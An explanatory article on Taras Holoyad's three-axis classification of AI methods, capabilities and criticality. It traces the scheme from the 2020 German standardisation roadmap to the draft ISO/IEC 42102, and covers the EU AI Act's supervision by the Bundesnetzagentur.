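# Taras Holoyad's classification scheme for AI methods, capabilities and systems

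## Who Taras Holoyad is and why regulators want AI systems classified

Taras Holoyad is an electrical engineer who works on AI standardisation at the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency, in Mainz. In 2021 Holoyad, Thomas Schmid, Wolfgang Hildesheim and K. Schumacher published the AI Methods, Capabilities and Criticality (AI-MC²) Grid, a scheme for describing AI applications. The grid has three axes: AI methods (the techniques an application works by, such as search or a neural network), AI capabilities (what it can do, such as recognising images) and criticality (the harm it could do). A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 42102, also describes AI systems by methods and capabilities.

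Two years later the scheme became the framework for a book, *Künstliche Intelligenz managen und verstehen* ("Managing and Understanding Artificial Intelligence") by Schmid, Hildesheim and Holoyad (2023). The 312-page book is for managers, developers and regulators. One of its four parts sets out the three-dimensional taxonomy. The others cover the basics of AI, its use in practice, and trustworthiness, standards and regulation. The practical cases include a virtual assistant for customer service and object recognition in aerial images. The discussion of European regulation concentrates on medical devices.

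Both of Holoyad's co-editors are involved in standards work. Schmid, a computer scientist at Martin Luther University Halle-Wittenberg and at Lancaster University in Leipzig, helped shape the classification of AI systems in Germany's standardisation roadmap. Hildesheim sits on the boards of the AI working group at Bitkom, the German digital industry association, and the AI committee at DIN, the German Institute for Standardization. Hildesheim is also a delegate to JTC 21, the European committee that writes AI standards.

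### The Bundesnetzagentur as AI supervisor

Holoyad's employer, the Bundesnetzagentur, is best known for regulating energy, telecommunications, post and railways. It is now also Germany's main supervisor under the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems based on the risk they pose. The German law implementing the Act took effect on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, makes the agency the market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale or in use, wherever the law names no other. The law gives large areas to other authorities. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI tied directly to the financial business of the firms it oversees, existing product authorities continue to oversee the goods they already inspect, and the federal states are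 responsible for AI in their own public bodies. For high-risk systems in law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes, the law sets up an independent chamber inside the agency. Its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, and they may not take instructions from outside.

The agency also runs a coordination centre for the other authorities, receives complaints from the public and must operate at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which firms can develop and test AI systems. Some of its new work involves classification. On request, and under an agreement with the responsible ministry, it advises public bodies on whether a piece of software counts as an AI system and whether it is high-risk. Its service desk offers an online tool that gives a first estimate of a system's risk level. The advice and the tool both use the legal categories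 of the AI Act.

Standards work, Holoyad's field, now has a basis in statute too, because the law requires the agency to contribute its expertise to national and international standards committees. It is less clear whether the agency has the staff for this. In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kilian (2026) told a parliamentary committee that the March 2026 draft law provided 43 posts, 33.2 of them for specialist tasks, and that the plans made no recognisable allowance for committee work. According to Kilian, Spain's AI agency had about 55 staff, with a somewhat narrower remit and a much smaller AI industry. Kilian is on the board of the German AI Association and is also calling for more staff on behalf of its members, who want quick and predictable procedures.

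### How law, standards and conformity assessment fit together

According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI standardisation*, EU product law states only the essential requirements and leaves out the technical means of meeting them. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to keep records of their operation. A standard on logging can then specify what a system should record and how.

The European Commission first sends a standardisation request to the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Experts from companies, universities, public authorities and interest groups then draft the standards by consensus. According to the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, Commission representatives attend the meetings but do not write the text. The Commission reviews the finished standard and, if it accepts it, publishes a reference in the EU's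 Official Journal, with an annex that matches clauses of the standard to requirements of the law.

If a provider follows a standard cited in this way, called a harmonised standard, the law requires authorities to presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. This is known as the presumption of conformity. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider who meets the law by other means has to show compliance without the presumption.

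Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. Depending on the product, either the maker or an outside body carries it out. A public authority must approve outside bodies, and in Germany most of this power stays with the authorities that already hold it under existing product law. The Federal Office for Information Security provisionally holds this power for biometric systems.

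AI standards committees exist at three levels. SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, works internationally. JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, works at European level and writes the standards meant to support the AI Act. In Germany, DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart DKE run a joint committee that coordinates German positions and links them with the work in JTC 21 and SC 42. Experts who want to join JTC 21 apply through a national body of this kind.

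The European committee, JTC 21, can adopt an international standard whole or refer to it, and the Commission prefers this where the text fits the law. Otherwise, JTC 21 has to write its own. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and JTC 21 had published 18, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality and standards portal. The openness of these consensus committees is a public matter because they write texts with legal consequences outside the legislature. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

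### The case for a common classification

Holoyad and his three co-authors proposed the grid in 2021, when the AI Act was still a Commission proposal. They expected the Act's conformity assessments to rest on standards, and argued that those standards would need a reliable way to describe what they covered. They named five practical benefits.

The first was a better overview of the market for customers and policy makers. By 2018, business analysts had counted more than 1,000 AI start-ups in the United States alone, and cloud companies were selling ready-made image recognition, translation and speech services. Products with similar descriptions may work quite differently, and without shared terms a buyer has little information to judge them by. Shared terms would also help developers find established components to reuse, and would give investors and managers a framework for deciding where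 to invest.

The remaining two benefits matter most to regulators. The four argued that a common classification would give risk and compliance assessments a sound foundation and help organisations put standards into practice. An assessor who knows that a product relies on a neural network can look for tests designed for neural networks. If the product draws its conclusions from hand-written rules, those tests may not apply. The four illustrated all five expected benefits with worked examples but did not test them with buyers or regulators.

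### Two talks to ETSI in 2023

Holoyad's slides for ETSI's committee on testing and specification methods show what standards writers lacked at the time. He gave the first talk on 1 and 2 June 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. In *SR on AI* ("SR" means "standardisation request"), Holoyad (2023) compared three definitions of an AI system. The Commission's 2021 draft covered software built with techniques listed in an annex. Parliament and the Council both removed the list, though the Council's version still mentioned machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, while Parliament's named no techniques. A classification of methods would have been clearly useful for a law that defined AI by its methods, but the legislators were already moving away from that idea.

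In the same talk, Holoyad said the standards were due by 30 April 2025. He also said European experts had joined work on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, too late to align it with Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management. JTC 21 therefore planned its own standards where the international ones did not fit. Holoyad credited these points to a presentation Tatjana Evas had given to JTC 21 the month before.

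By the second talk, in Mainz on 26 and 27 September 2023, JTC 21 had a work programme. In *European standardisation synergy*, Holoyad (2023) listed the existing projects and gaps for each of the request's ten topics. The list came from that programme, so the gaps are JTC 21's findings as Holoyad presented them. The table compares them with the state of the standards in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

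| Topic of the request | Gaps on Holoyad's slides, September 2023 | State in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Quality management system fitted to the AI Act | EN 18286 published; risk management standard in draft |
| Quality and governance of datasets | Data quality and treatment of bias under the AI Act | Two European standards in draft |
| Record keeping | None listed | Logging standard in draft |
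| Transparency for users | Transparency under the AI Act, to complement ISO/IEC 12792 | ISO/IEC 12792 published; European standard in draft |
| Human oversight | None listed | European standard in draft |
| Accuracy | Computer vision; classification; regression, recommendation and clustering; guidance on improvement and thresholds | Standards for computer vision and for the four other task types in draft |
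| Robustness | Taxonomies for language processing and computer vision; guidance on improvement and thresholds; assessment of AI that is not a neural network | Published series covers neural networks |
| Cybersecurity | None listed | European standard in draft |
| Quality management | None listed here | EN 18286 published |
| Conformity assessment | Data quality and bias; testing; rules for audit bodies; competence of auditors; a framework fitted to the AI Act | ISO/IEC 42006 published; testing series and European framework in draft |

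Several of these gaps concern a particular method or capability. Standards writers had a project for testing the robustness of neural networks, but none for symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, or for other kinds of machine learning. They planned to measure accuracy in language processing but not in computer vision. Someone has to know which methods a product uses and what it does to see which standards cover it and which are missing. This supports the 2021 argument, although it does not show that the grid's categories are the right ones.

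JTC 21 has closed the gap in quality management more fully than any other. ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act, so the Commission asked for a separate standard, and EN 18286 appeared in 2026. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286. It was the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI systems.

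ISO/IEC 42006 partly fills another gap by setting requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning the way an organisation runs its AI work. Holoyad's slide asked for requirements for bodies that certify the AI products themselves. The conformity assessment framework for the AI Act, prEN 18285, was still a draft in July 2026. Portail Qualité's selection of major standards contains no title on the robustness of AI methods other than neural networks, or on the competence of auditors.

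The committees missed the April 2025 deadline by a wide margin. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure to save time, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Each draft still goes through a public enquiry, in which national members and stakeholders comment, but a draft that passes can skip the formal vote and be published directly. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version. The cybersecurity draft reached the enquiry only in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. Legislators also changed the law's timetable by amending the AI Act in 2026, and the Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

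## How the scheme describes an AI application

*The AI Methods, Capabilities and Criticality Grid*, a 2021 journal article by Schmid, Hildesheim and colleagues, defines the categories for each of the grid's three axes. It takes the distinction between methods and capabilities from a position paper by the EU's expert group on AI. These two axes form a matrix that shows which methods produce which capabilities, and Germany's 2020 standardisation roadmap already contained a matrix of this kind. Users can classify an application on one, two or all three axes, and can split a complex product into parts and classify each part separately.

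### Methods

AI researchers often divide methods into symbolic ones and sub-symbolic ones, which learn patterns from data. Schmid and colleagues considered this division incomplete because it neglects search, optimisation and planning, where many techniques combine both approaches, and because hybrid systems were becoming more common. They instead sorted AI methods into four families and subdivided each family down to named techniques.

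The family of problem solving, optimisation, planning and decision making includes some of the earliest AI methods. A search program, for example, starts with a goal and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches it. In chess, it must also account for the replies of an opponent with a conflicting goal. Optimisation methods look for the best solution, regardless of the path to it. An evolutionary algorithm tries many candidate solutions, keeps the better ones and varies them to produce the next round.

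Knowledge representation and reasoning covers programs that apply general rules to individual cases. Developers write down what they know about a subject, for instance in an ontology, which defines concepts and the logical relations between them. The program then draws conclusions from this knowledge. Classical logic is enough if the knowledge is certain. For uncertain knowledge, developers can use Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities as new evidence arrives, or fuzzy sets, in which an object can belong to a category by degrees.

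Machine learning works in the opposite direction, from individual cases to general rules. In supervised learning, the training examples come with the correct answers, so a neural network can learn to recognise a stop sign from labelled photographs. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no answers. The k-means algorithm, for example, groups similar items into clusters. In reinforcement learning, a system receives feedback on whether it reached its goal, but not the exact answer.

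Hybrid learning combines methods from the other families. For example, developers can train a neural network by using an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the strength of its connections. Much of the research in this family combines machine learning with explicit knowledge, and some of the resulting systems let people extract readable rules from a trained network.

Many methods fit more than one family. Schmid and colleagues assigned these according to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, or to the category for which researchers first proposed the method. They described their tables as an incomplete snapshot that would need additions as new technologies appeared. They were also considering an online version that others could discuss and refine.

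The assignment rule makes classifications more consistent, but it classifies methods by their history, which may not be what an assessor needs. Expert systems usually draw conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists. The article lists them among the decision-making methods but puts other rule-based approaches under knowledge representation and reasoning. An assessor looking for every product that needs tests for rule-based AI would have to search both families. The label "hybrid" is even less informative on its own, because the right tests depend on which methods the product combines.

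### Capabilities

In *Proposal for a Common Classification of AI Systems*, a 2022 slide presentation for JTC 21, Holoyad described methods as the perspective of mathematics, physics and computer science, and capabilities as the perspective of psychology, biology and cognitive science.

Schmid and colleagues based the capabilities on research into human learning. The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom had divided human abilities into cognitive, affective and psychomotor (muscle control) domains. They derived one AI capability from each domain. The cognitive domain became processing and understanding, the psychomotor domain became acting, and the affective domain, which they took to mean the processing of sensory impressions, became sensing. They added communicating as a fourth capability after observing that many AI systems interact with their surroundings.

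For sensing, Schmid and colleagues followed research on the human senses. The ancient Greeks counted five, but recent schemes include between 8 and 17. Some of these are internal senses such as balance, and many researchers treat touch as a combination of temperature, pressure and pain. Researchers now tend to count modalities, the forms in which sensory information becomes available for further processing, instead of sense organs, and Schmid and colleagues recommended grouping AI sensing the same way. By 2021 AI had made significant progress with images, sounds and touch, but applications for smell and taste were still rare. Human senses are an imperfect template for machines because technical sensors can also detect things people cannot perceive directly, such as magnetic fields.

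The categories for processing and understanding come from a revised version of Bloom's taxonomy by Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl, which has two dimensions. One is the kind of knowledge involved:

- factual knowledge, such as terms and details
- conceptual knowledge, such as categories, principles and theories
- procedural knowledge, such as techniques and when to use them
- metacognitive knowledge, such as strategies and knowledge about oneself

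The other dimension is the cognitive level, which has six levels from basic to advanced. For conceptual knowledge, a person can recognise or classify information at the basic levels, provide or differentiate it at the middle levels, and determine or assemble it at the advanced levels. Four kinds of knowledge at six levels give 24 capabilities.

These are human capabilities, and Schmid and colleagues noted that AI systems at the time had only some of them. Their examples of AI capabilities are broader, such as remembering, evaluating, deciding and predicting. Neither of the article's case studies uses the 24 combinations, so it remains untested whether this much detail helps anyone classify a product.

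Acting can be physical, as when a robot moves an arm, or non-physical, as when a software agent carries out a step in an office process. Communicating is harder to define, and communication researchers have long disagreed about it. The simplest definition is the transmission of information. A more demanding one also requires a system to distinguish the content of a message from the sender's reasons for sending it. Schmid and colleagues treated communicating as a higher-level capability that also requires sensing and understanding.

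The areas therefore overlap, and a single product will often fall into several of them. Robotics is another example. The article places it under acting but lists perception and sensor technology among robotic activities, and these could just as well come under sensing.

### Criticality

The third axis comes from the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the German government on data, algorithms and AI. The government set it up in July 2018 with members from science, politics and industry as well as privacy and consumer advocates, according to the BfDI, Germany's federal data protection commissioner. In its 2019 opinion, the commission defined criticality as a system's potential for harm and assessed it by how likely and how severe that harm would be.

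Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how badly individuals could suffer, how many people the system affects and what it could do to society as a whole. Likelihood depends partly on the algorithm's role in the decision and on whether anyone can reverse the effects. The assessment covers the whole sociotechnical system, including the training data and the people who build and operate the software.

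The Data Ethics Commission distinguished three roles an algorithm can have in a decision. In an algorithm-based decision, a person decides with the help of calculated information. In an algorithm-driven decision, a person still decides, but the system's output restricts their real freedom to choose. In an algorithm-determined decision, the consequences follow automatically. Schmid and colleagues adopted this distinction as one of the influences on criticality.

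The Data Ethics Commission then drew a pyramid of five levels, and Schmid and colleagues gave examples for each. They assumed that a large share of AI applications would fall into level 1. The table combines their examples with the controls in both documents. Each level from 2 to 4 adds to the controls of the one below.

| Level | Potential for harm | Examples from the 2021 article | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
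| 1 | None or negligible | Purchase recommendations; anomaly detection in industrial production | No special regulation; a check for correctness |
| 2 | Some | Non-personalised dynamic pricing; automatic settlement of claims | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, audits |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Automated credit allocation; fully automated logistics | Approval before use, checks by third parties |
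| 4 | Serious | AI-based medical diagnostics; autonomous driving | Publication of algorithms and parameters, a live interface to the system |
| 5 | Untenable | Autonomous weapons; real-time biometric identification in public | Complete or partial ban |

The two documents differ on the purpose of the live interface. The Data Ethics Commission wanted it for continuous oversight by supervisory bodies. Schmid and colleagues described an interface for "direct influence on the system", which suggests a power to intervene as well as observe.

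A larger problem is that the grid does not contain a criteria-based scheme for deciding on a level. The Data Ethics Commission had called the five levels a useful first stage and recommended that legislators develop such a scheme. Schmid and colleagues wanted developers and testers to be able to assess criticality, but they assigned levels to their examples without rating likelihood or severity. Holoyad's slides describe the risk classes as "externally identified", which means that someone has to determine the level by other means before entering it in the grid. The EU legislators later chose different risk categories for the AI Act.

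Bitkom, the German digital industry association, had criticised the vague boundaries between levels before the grid appeared. Its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020) argued that nobody could reliably separate "some" potential for harm from "regular or significant" or "serious" potential, and that levels 3 and 4 were especially hard to tell apart. Bitkom also objected that the Data Ethics Commission had not defined level 5 or given criteria for choosing between a complete and a partial ban.

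Bitkom represents companies that would have had to follow the new rules, and some of its criticism is unfair. It complained that likelihood seemed to play no part in the assessment, although the Data Ethics Commission had named it as one of the assessment's two elements. But Bitkom's criticism of the boundaries is sound, and it also applies to the grid, because Schmid and colleagues adopted the levels without defining them more precisely.

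Bitkom also doubted that anyone could sort algorithms into fixed levels in advance, because developers adapt them for new purposes and combine them with other software. The level would have to depend on the use. Marit Hansen, the data protection commissioner for the state of Schleswig-Holstein, presented the pyramid in much this way. Hansen (2019), in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*, used dynamic pricing as the example for levels 2 to 4, with personalised prices and the seller's market power as the aggravating factors, so the same kind of software can call for quite different controls.

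### Traffic sign recognition

Schmid and colleagues made the same point with their first case study, a system that reads speed limits and other traffic signs from camera images. The system is easy to place on the first two axes. Its method is a convolutional neural network, a machine learning technique specialised for images, and its capability is image understanding, which the article puts under sensing. On its own, the system needs no capability to act or communicate.

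The criticality of a traffic sign recognition system depends on the vehicle. In a conventional garbage truck, the system only assists a human driver, who can ignore a wrong reading, so the potential for harm is low. In a self-driving car, the system's output may automatically change the speed or direction. Schmid and colleagues put that use at level 4. They called for approval procedures, audits and third-party checks, and suggested the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark as a test.

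This is the article's best argument for a separate criticality axis. The truck and the car could contain the same neural network, and so occupy the same place on the other two axes, yet they need different regulation. The method still matters to an assessor, because the quality of a neural network depends heavily on its training data and its workings are hard to inspect. A benchmark can measure how accurately the network reads signs, but not what the car does after a misreading, which largely determines the level 4 rating.

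Some details of the placement are doubtful. Schmid and colleagues wrote that the criticality of traffic sign recognition could range up to level 5, but they named no use that would deserve a ban. They also said that the task does not require the capability to understand. However, their section on processing and understanding lists recognising and classifying among the basic conceptual abilities, and assigning a camera image to a type of sign is a form of classification. Assessors could therefore cite the article to put the system under either sensing or processing and understanding.

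### Insurance claims

The second case study, automated insurance claims, is more complex. The insurer has to recognise the damage, gather information from text and other sources, evaluate the case and make the payment. These steps use almost all the capabilities in the grid. Recognising a dent in a photograph is sensing, evaluating the case is processing and understanding, and making the payment is acting. More advanced systems may also communicate with the customer in writing or speech.

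Insurers typically use neural networks or other learning algorithms to analyse images, but can evaluate a case with either formal rules or machine learning. Hybrid learning and planning and decision-making methods were possible in theory but not widespread.

Because the steps differ so much, Schmid and colleagues rated each one separately. For a dented fender, they put case evaluation and payment at level 3, reasoning that the claim is decided and settled there, and the other steps at level 2. An insurer or regulator could then concentrate on the two higher-rated steps and set audit requirements to suit the method used. For example, auditors can read the rules if case evaluation follows written ones, but if it relies on a neural network, they may have to feed it test claims and examine the results.

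Breaking the product into steps is useful, but the ratings conflict with the article's own list of examples, which puts automatic settlement of claims at level 2. At level 2 an insurer would have to be transparent and accept audits, while at level 3 it might also need approval before using the system. The list may refer to a simpler kind of claims handling, or it may give only a rough overall rating. The article has no rule for combining the steps' ratings into one rating for the product. If the highest rating counts, which is the cautious choice, even the claim for a dented fender belongs at level 3.

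The article's other insurance example is harder to defend. Schmid and colleagues compared the dented fender with damage in a nuclear power plant, where they thought the risk could reach level 5, the level for applications that the state should ban. But the accident has already happened when the claim arrives, so claims software does not cause it. The software could value the damage wrongly, refuse a justified claim or pay an unjustified one. These errors could be very serious because the sums are large and there may be many victims, so the strict controls of level 4 might be appropriate. An insurer could also reduce the risk without a ban by leaving the final decision to a human assessor.

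The example confuses the size of a possible loss with whether the use is acceptable. This mistake is easy to make because the pyramid uses a single scale, which can suggest that a large enough loss leads to a ban. Levels 1 to 4 describe increasing potential for harm, while level 5 adds a judgement that the harm is untenable. To justify a ban, an assessor would have to show that no safeguards could make the use acceptable.

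Holoyad's 2022 slides make the role of level 5 even less clear. They limit the classification to AI systems "not created to harm humans", and give monitoring, sorting and killing as examples of such harm. This excludes autonomous weapons, which Schmid et al. and Hansen had both used as an example of level 5, and may also exclude biometric surveillance in public places. The slides keep "unacceptable damage risk" as the top level of the axis, but give no example of a system that would still belong there.

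## From the German roadmap to a draft international standard

All three axes of the grid appeared in print before the 2021 article. DIN's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) contains a diagram with the same four method families, four groups of capabilities and five levels of potential harm. DIN, DKE and some 300 experts from industry, research, public bodies and civil society spent about a year on the roadmap, which surveys existing AI standards and identifies over 70 needs for new ones.

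The roadmap's list of authors includes Holoyad, Schmid, Hildesheim and Schumacher, who published the grid the following year. The list covers the whole roadmap, so it does not show who wrote the classification. But the chapter refers readers to a recent pocket book from Beuth, DIN's publishing house, for details, and Holoyad's later slides cite a 2020 Beuth book by Schmid and others for the capabilities. These are probably the same book, in which case the roadmap and the 2021 article drew on the same group's work.

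### The matrix and the labelling idea

The roadmap's matrix has about 40 classes of method as rows and 24 capabilities as columns. The methods range from search strategies to dialogue-based learning, and the capabilities from image understanding to machine translation. A filled square means developers often use the method to achieve the capability, and an empty square means they rarely or never do. Someone buying translation software could read down the machine translation column to see which methods to expect.

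The matrix describes common practice, not what is technically possible. One symbol covers both "rarely" and "never", so a reader cannot tell an unusual combination from one that nobody uses. Yet an assessor may need the most help with unusual combinations, because they are less likely to have established tests.

A matrix of common practice also goes out of date quickly. The roadmap's examples of neural networks include several older designs but not the transformer, which Google researchers had introduced in 2017 and which today's language models use.

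DIN suggested in a single sentence that the matrix could support a duty to label AI applications with their methods and capabilities. It did not specify who would have to attach the label or who would check it. The label also would not distinguish the traffic sign recognition system in a garbage truck from the one in a self-driving car, two vehicles the roadmap had already compared.

An assessor can choose a test based on a system's method and capability, but the pass mark depends on the system's criticality. The roadmap's figures for traffic sign recognition illustrate this. In a test of 12 cars on a course with 40 speed limit signs, the worst system recognised 32.5% of the signs and the best 95%. For autonomous driving, the roadmap called for a detection rate of 99.9%. Even for a system that only assists the driver, it warned of considerable product liability risks below 80%.

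### How criticality left the scheme

Criticality was one of the roadmap's main topics in 2020. One of its five overarching recommendations was to check quickly at the start whether an AI system could endanger fundamental rights or democratic values at all, so that developers of harmless systems could continue without further ethical checks. In the chapter on classification, certification was expected to be possible for levels 1 to 4 but was ruled out for level 5, because a certificate could not ensure that such a system would do no serious harm.

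The same chapter acknowledged that the Data Ethics Commission's pyramid was unfinished. It called for a procedure for legal and ethical assessment, and for additional dimensions to describe possible harm more precisely. The 2021 article used the pyramid but included neither the procedure nor the additional dimensions.

The roadmap also had a separate classification by autonomy, which used the Data Ethics Commission's three roles for an algorithm in a decision. The 2021 article moved these roles under criticality and dropped autonomy as a separate classification.

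In 2022 Holoyad presented a proposal from the joint DIN and DKE committee to the European committee JTC 21. The proposal's title limited the classification to methods and capabilities. The slides still included the three-dimensional diagram, but as an "example of use" in which the user adds risk classes from an outside source. They mentioned possible damage to physical and mental well-being, finances, data and fairness. The labelling idea also returned, now as harmonised labels for AI applications.

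The slides do not explain why criticality is no longer part of the core scheme. The European Commission had proposed its own risk categories in the draft AI Act, so JTC 21 probably had little use for a second set from a German advisory body.

The other reason matters more for an international standard. The roadmap had warned that World Trade Organization principles prevent ISO and IEC from using standards to spread values that lack international acceptance. Countries can more easily agree on whether a product contains a neural network than on whether a use of AI is unacceptable. Removing criticality made the scheme easier to standardise, but assessors could no longer use it to decide how strict a test should be.

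The second edition of DIN's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which involved more than 570 experts, also moved closer to the AI Act, and its introduction has a section on the Act's risk classification. The summary still lists classifications as a basic topic, alongside terminology and ethics, but mentions neither the matrix nor the pyramid. None of the six main recommendations concerns classification, and they no longer include the initial criticality check.

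### The international project

The scheme next went to SC 42, the international committee. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, its parent committee, SC 42 agreed to ballot a new project titled "Taxonomy of AI system methods and capabilities". The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Taxonomy of AI system methods and capabilities* (2023) shows that SC 42 registered the project on 23 August 2023. The project had the same two axes as the German proposal to JTC 21.

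There is also good evidence that Holoyad edits the standard. In October 2024 SC 42 re-appointed "Taras Hoyland (Germany)" as project editor of ISO/IEC 42102, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). This is almost certainly a misspelling of Holoyad's name, and "re-appoints" means that the editor already had the job. A project editor maintains the text and incorporates comments from the national members, who decide what the standard contains, so the role does not make Holoyad its sole author.

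At the same meeting, SC 42 gave the project nine more months and set a new publication date of 30 April 2027. The United Kingdom objected, for reasons the resolution does not record. The United Kingdom also objected to five other resolutions that week, but not when a project on verifying and validating AI systems received an extension of the same length.

Meanwhile, BSI's *NWIP Taxonomy AI system methods and capabilities*, posted on the British standards body's website, proposed a European standard based on ISO/IEC 42102 under the Vienna Agreement, which lets ISO and CEN develop a standard together. The proposal described the working draft as editorially and technically complete, although international negotiations on its content were continuing.

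The proposal lists nearly 20 uses for the taxonomy, including uniform labels, product documentation and the choice of tests for particular pairs of methods and capabilities. Only one use involves criticality. A user could describe a system's technical composition with the taxonomy while outlining criticality levels that depend on the context, which is close to the arrangement in Holoyad's 2022 slides.

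The European project began on 28 October 2024, according to DIN's *Information technology* project page. The German project to adopt the European standard followed on 3 December, and DIN's *Information technology* page for it still has "taxonomy" in the English title.

By November 2025 the title and scope had changed. The committee draft, the first version that goes to all the committee's members for comment, reached stage 30.60 on 14 November. It appeared as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities* (2025). The document now provides "a framework of descriptors to support the consistent characterization" of methods and capabilities, instead of guidance on classification.

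The new wording suits the scheme better, although the German title still uses "Taxonomie". A taxonomy normally sorts things into classes, and readers will expect each thing to belong to only one. Holoyad and the other three had never achieved this. Many methods fit more than one family, and the 2020 roadmap acknowledged that its capability groups were not sharply separate. With descriptors, an assessor can record everything that applies. But the new scope is also less ambitious, because two systems can share many descriptors without belonging to the same class.

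SC 42 registered the text as a draft international standard on 13 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's 2026 catalogue entry under the new title. ISO's page for the draft lists the start of a 12-week ballot among national members but no result. Germany took comments on the international draft until 7 September, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2026). It took comments on the European version from 12 June to 12 August, according to DIN's separate entry for it. The next European steps are the close of the enquiry and a formal vote, according to the Lithuanian page for CEN's *Information technology* (2026).

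### What the 2026 draft keeps and adds

The draft's table of contents, in DIN's *Informationstechnik* (2026), shows how much of the grid survives. The comparison below translates the German headings.

| Part of the scheme | 2021 grid | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Search and planning methods | Problem solving, optimisation, planning and decision making | "Conventional AI": search, optimisation, planning and plan recognition, decision making |
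| Knowledge-based methods | Knowledge representation and reasoning | "Symbolic AI": knowledge representation; logical, probabilistic and non-probabilistic reasoning |
| Machine learning | Includes supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning | Adds self-supervised learning |
| Hybrid methods | Hybrid learning | "Hybrid AI": hybrid neural systems, learning with knowledge, conversational learning |
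| Sensing | Grouped by form of sensory information | Processing of external and internal stimuli |
| Processing and understanding | Four kinds of knowledge at six cognitive levels | Processing of the same four kinds of knowledge |
| Acting | Physical and non-physical | Action control, both physical and through information technology |
| Communicating | Transmission of information, with more demanding definitions | Communication with and without feedback |
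| Emergent behaviour | No such group | Eleven kinds, including creativity, multimodality and generative behaviour |
| Criticality | Five levels | No clause |

The four method families have kept most of their content, and some subheadings repeat the 2020 roadmap almost word for word. The capabilities have changed more. The draft has no headings for the six cognitive levels, which neither case study in the 2021 article used. Its division of communication is also more practical, because an assessor can more easily observe whether a system responds to feedback than whether it understands a speaker's reasons for sending a message.

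Emergent behaviour is the largest addition. Besides creativity, multimodality (the use of several kinds of input or output, such as text and images) and generative behaviour, the group contains analysis, learning and adaptation, explanation and diagnosis. It also contains optimisation, decision making, search and problem solving, and planning. These last four largely repeat the names of the draft's conventional AI methods.

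This overlap is reasonable because a neural network can produce a plan without containing a planning algorithm, so planning can be both something a system does and a technique it uses. But the shared names could confuse people. If a manufacturer writes "planning" on a form, the assessor needs to know whether it refers to the method or the behaviour, because the tests may differ. An assessor can sometimes prove that a planning algorithm will find a valid plan if one exists, but usually has to test a planning neural network on many tasks.

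The draft has lists of descriptors, step-by-step guidance and worked tables for particular kinds of AI, such as computer vision, but no general matrix of methods and capabilities. One clause explains how tasks, components, methods and capabilities are related, with a diagram of a two-component system. This continues the grid's approach of splitting a complex product into parts.

The main worked example, a humanoid robot that plays football, shows the capabilities well because the robot has to see the ball, know the rules, move and coordinate with its team. The example is less useful to regulators than traffic signs or insurance claims, because it raises few questions about rights or serious harm. An informative annex, which contains no requirements, covers stakeholders, technological systems and fields of application, so users can still record some of the context that determines criticality.

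### A language-model agent in the grid

AI agents built on language models are a harder test for the scheme than a football robot. A developer first trains a transformer to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, then trains it further with examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. Next, the developer connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. When a user sets a task, the model writes a next step, such as a command to open a file. Other software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model continues until the task is finished.

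On the method axis of the 2021 grid, the agent belongs mainly to machine learning. Its initial training is self-supervised, which does not fit neatly into the grid's main types of learning. Each example has a correct answer, as in ordinary supervised learning, but that answer is the text that comes next, not a label someone added by hand.

The agent fills all four columns on the capability axis. It can sense if it accepts images or speech. It processes and understands documents, acts by running commands or submitting forms, and communicates with its user. The roadmap's finer list of 24 capabilities does not help much, because the agent can perform all seven of its language tasks, from text generation to dialogue. The columns for touch, smell and taste, and robotics are the most likely to stay empty.

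The table compares three such agents with the two case studies from the 2021 article.

| System | Method families | Capability groups |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign recognition | Machine learning | Sensing |
| Insurance claims handling | Machine learning, sometimes with formal rules | Sensing, processing and understanding, acting; sometimes communicating |
| Agent that writes software | Machine learning | All four |
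| Agent that serves customers | Machine learning | All four |
| Agent that manages patient records | Machine learning | All four |

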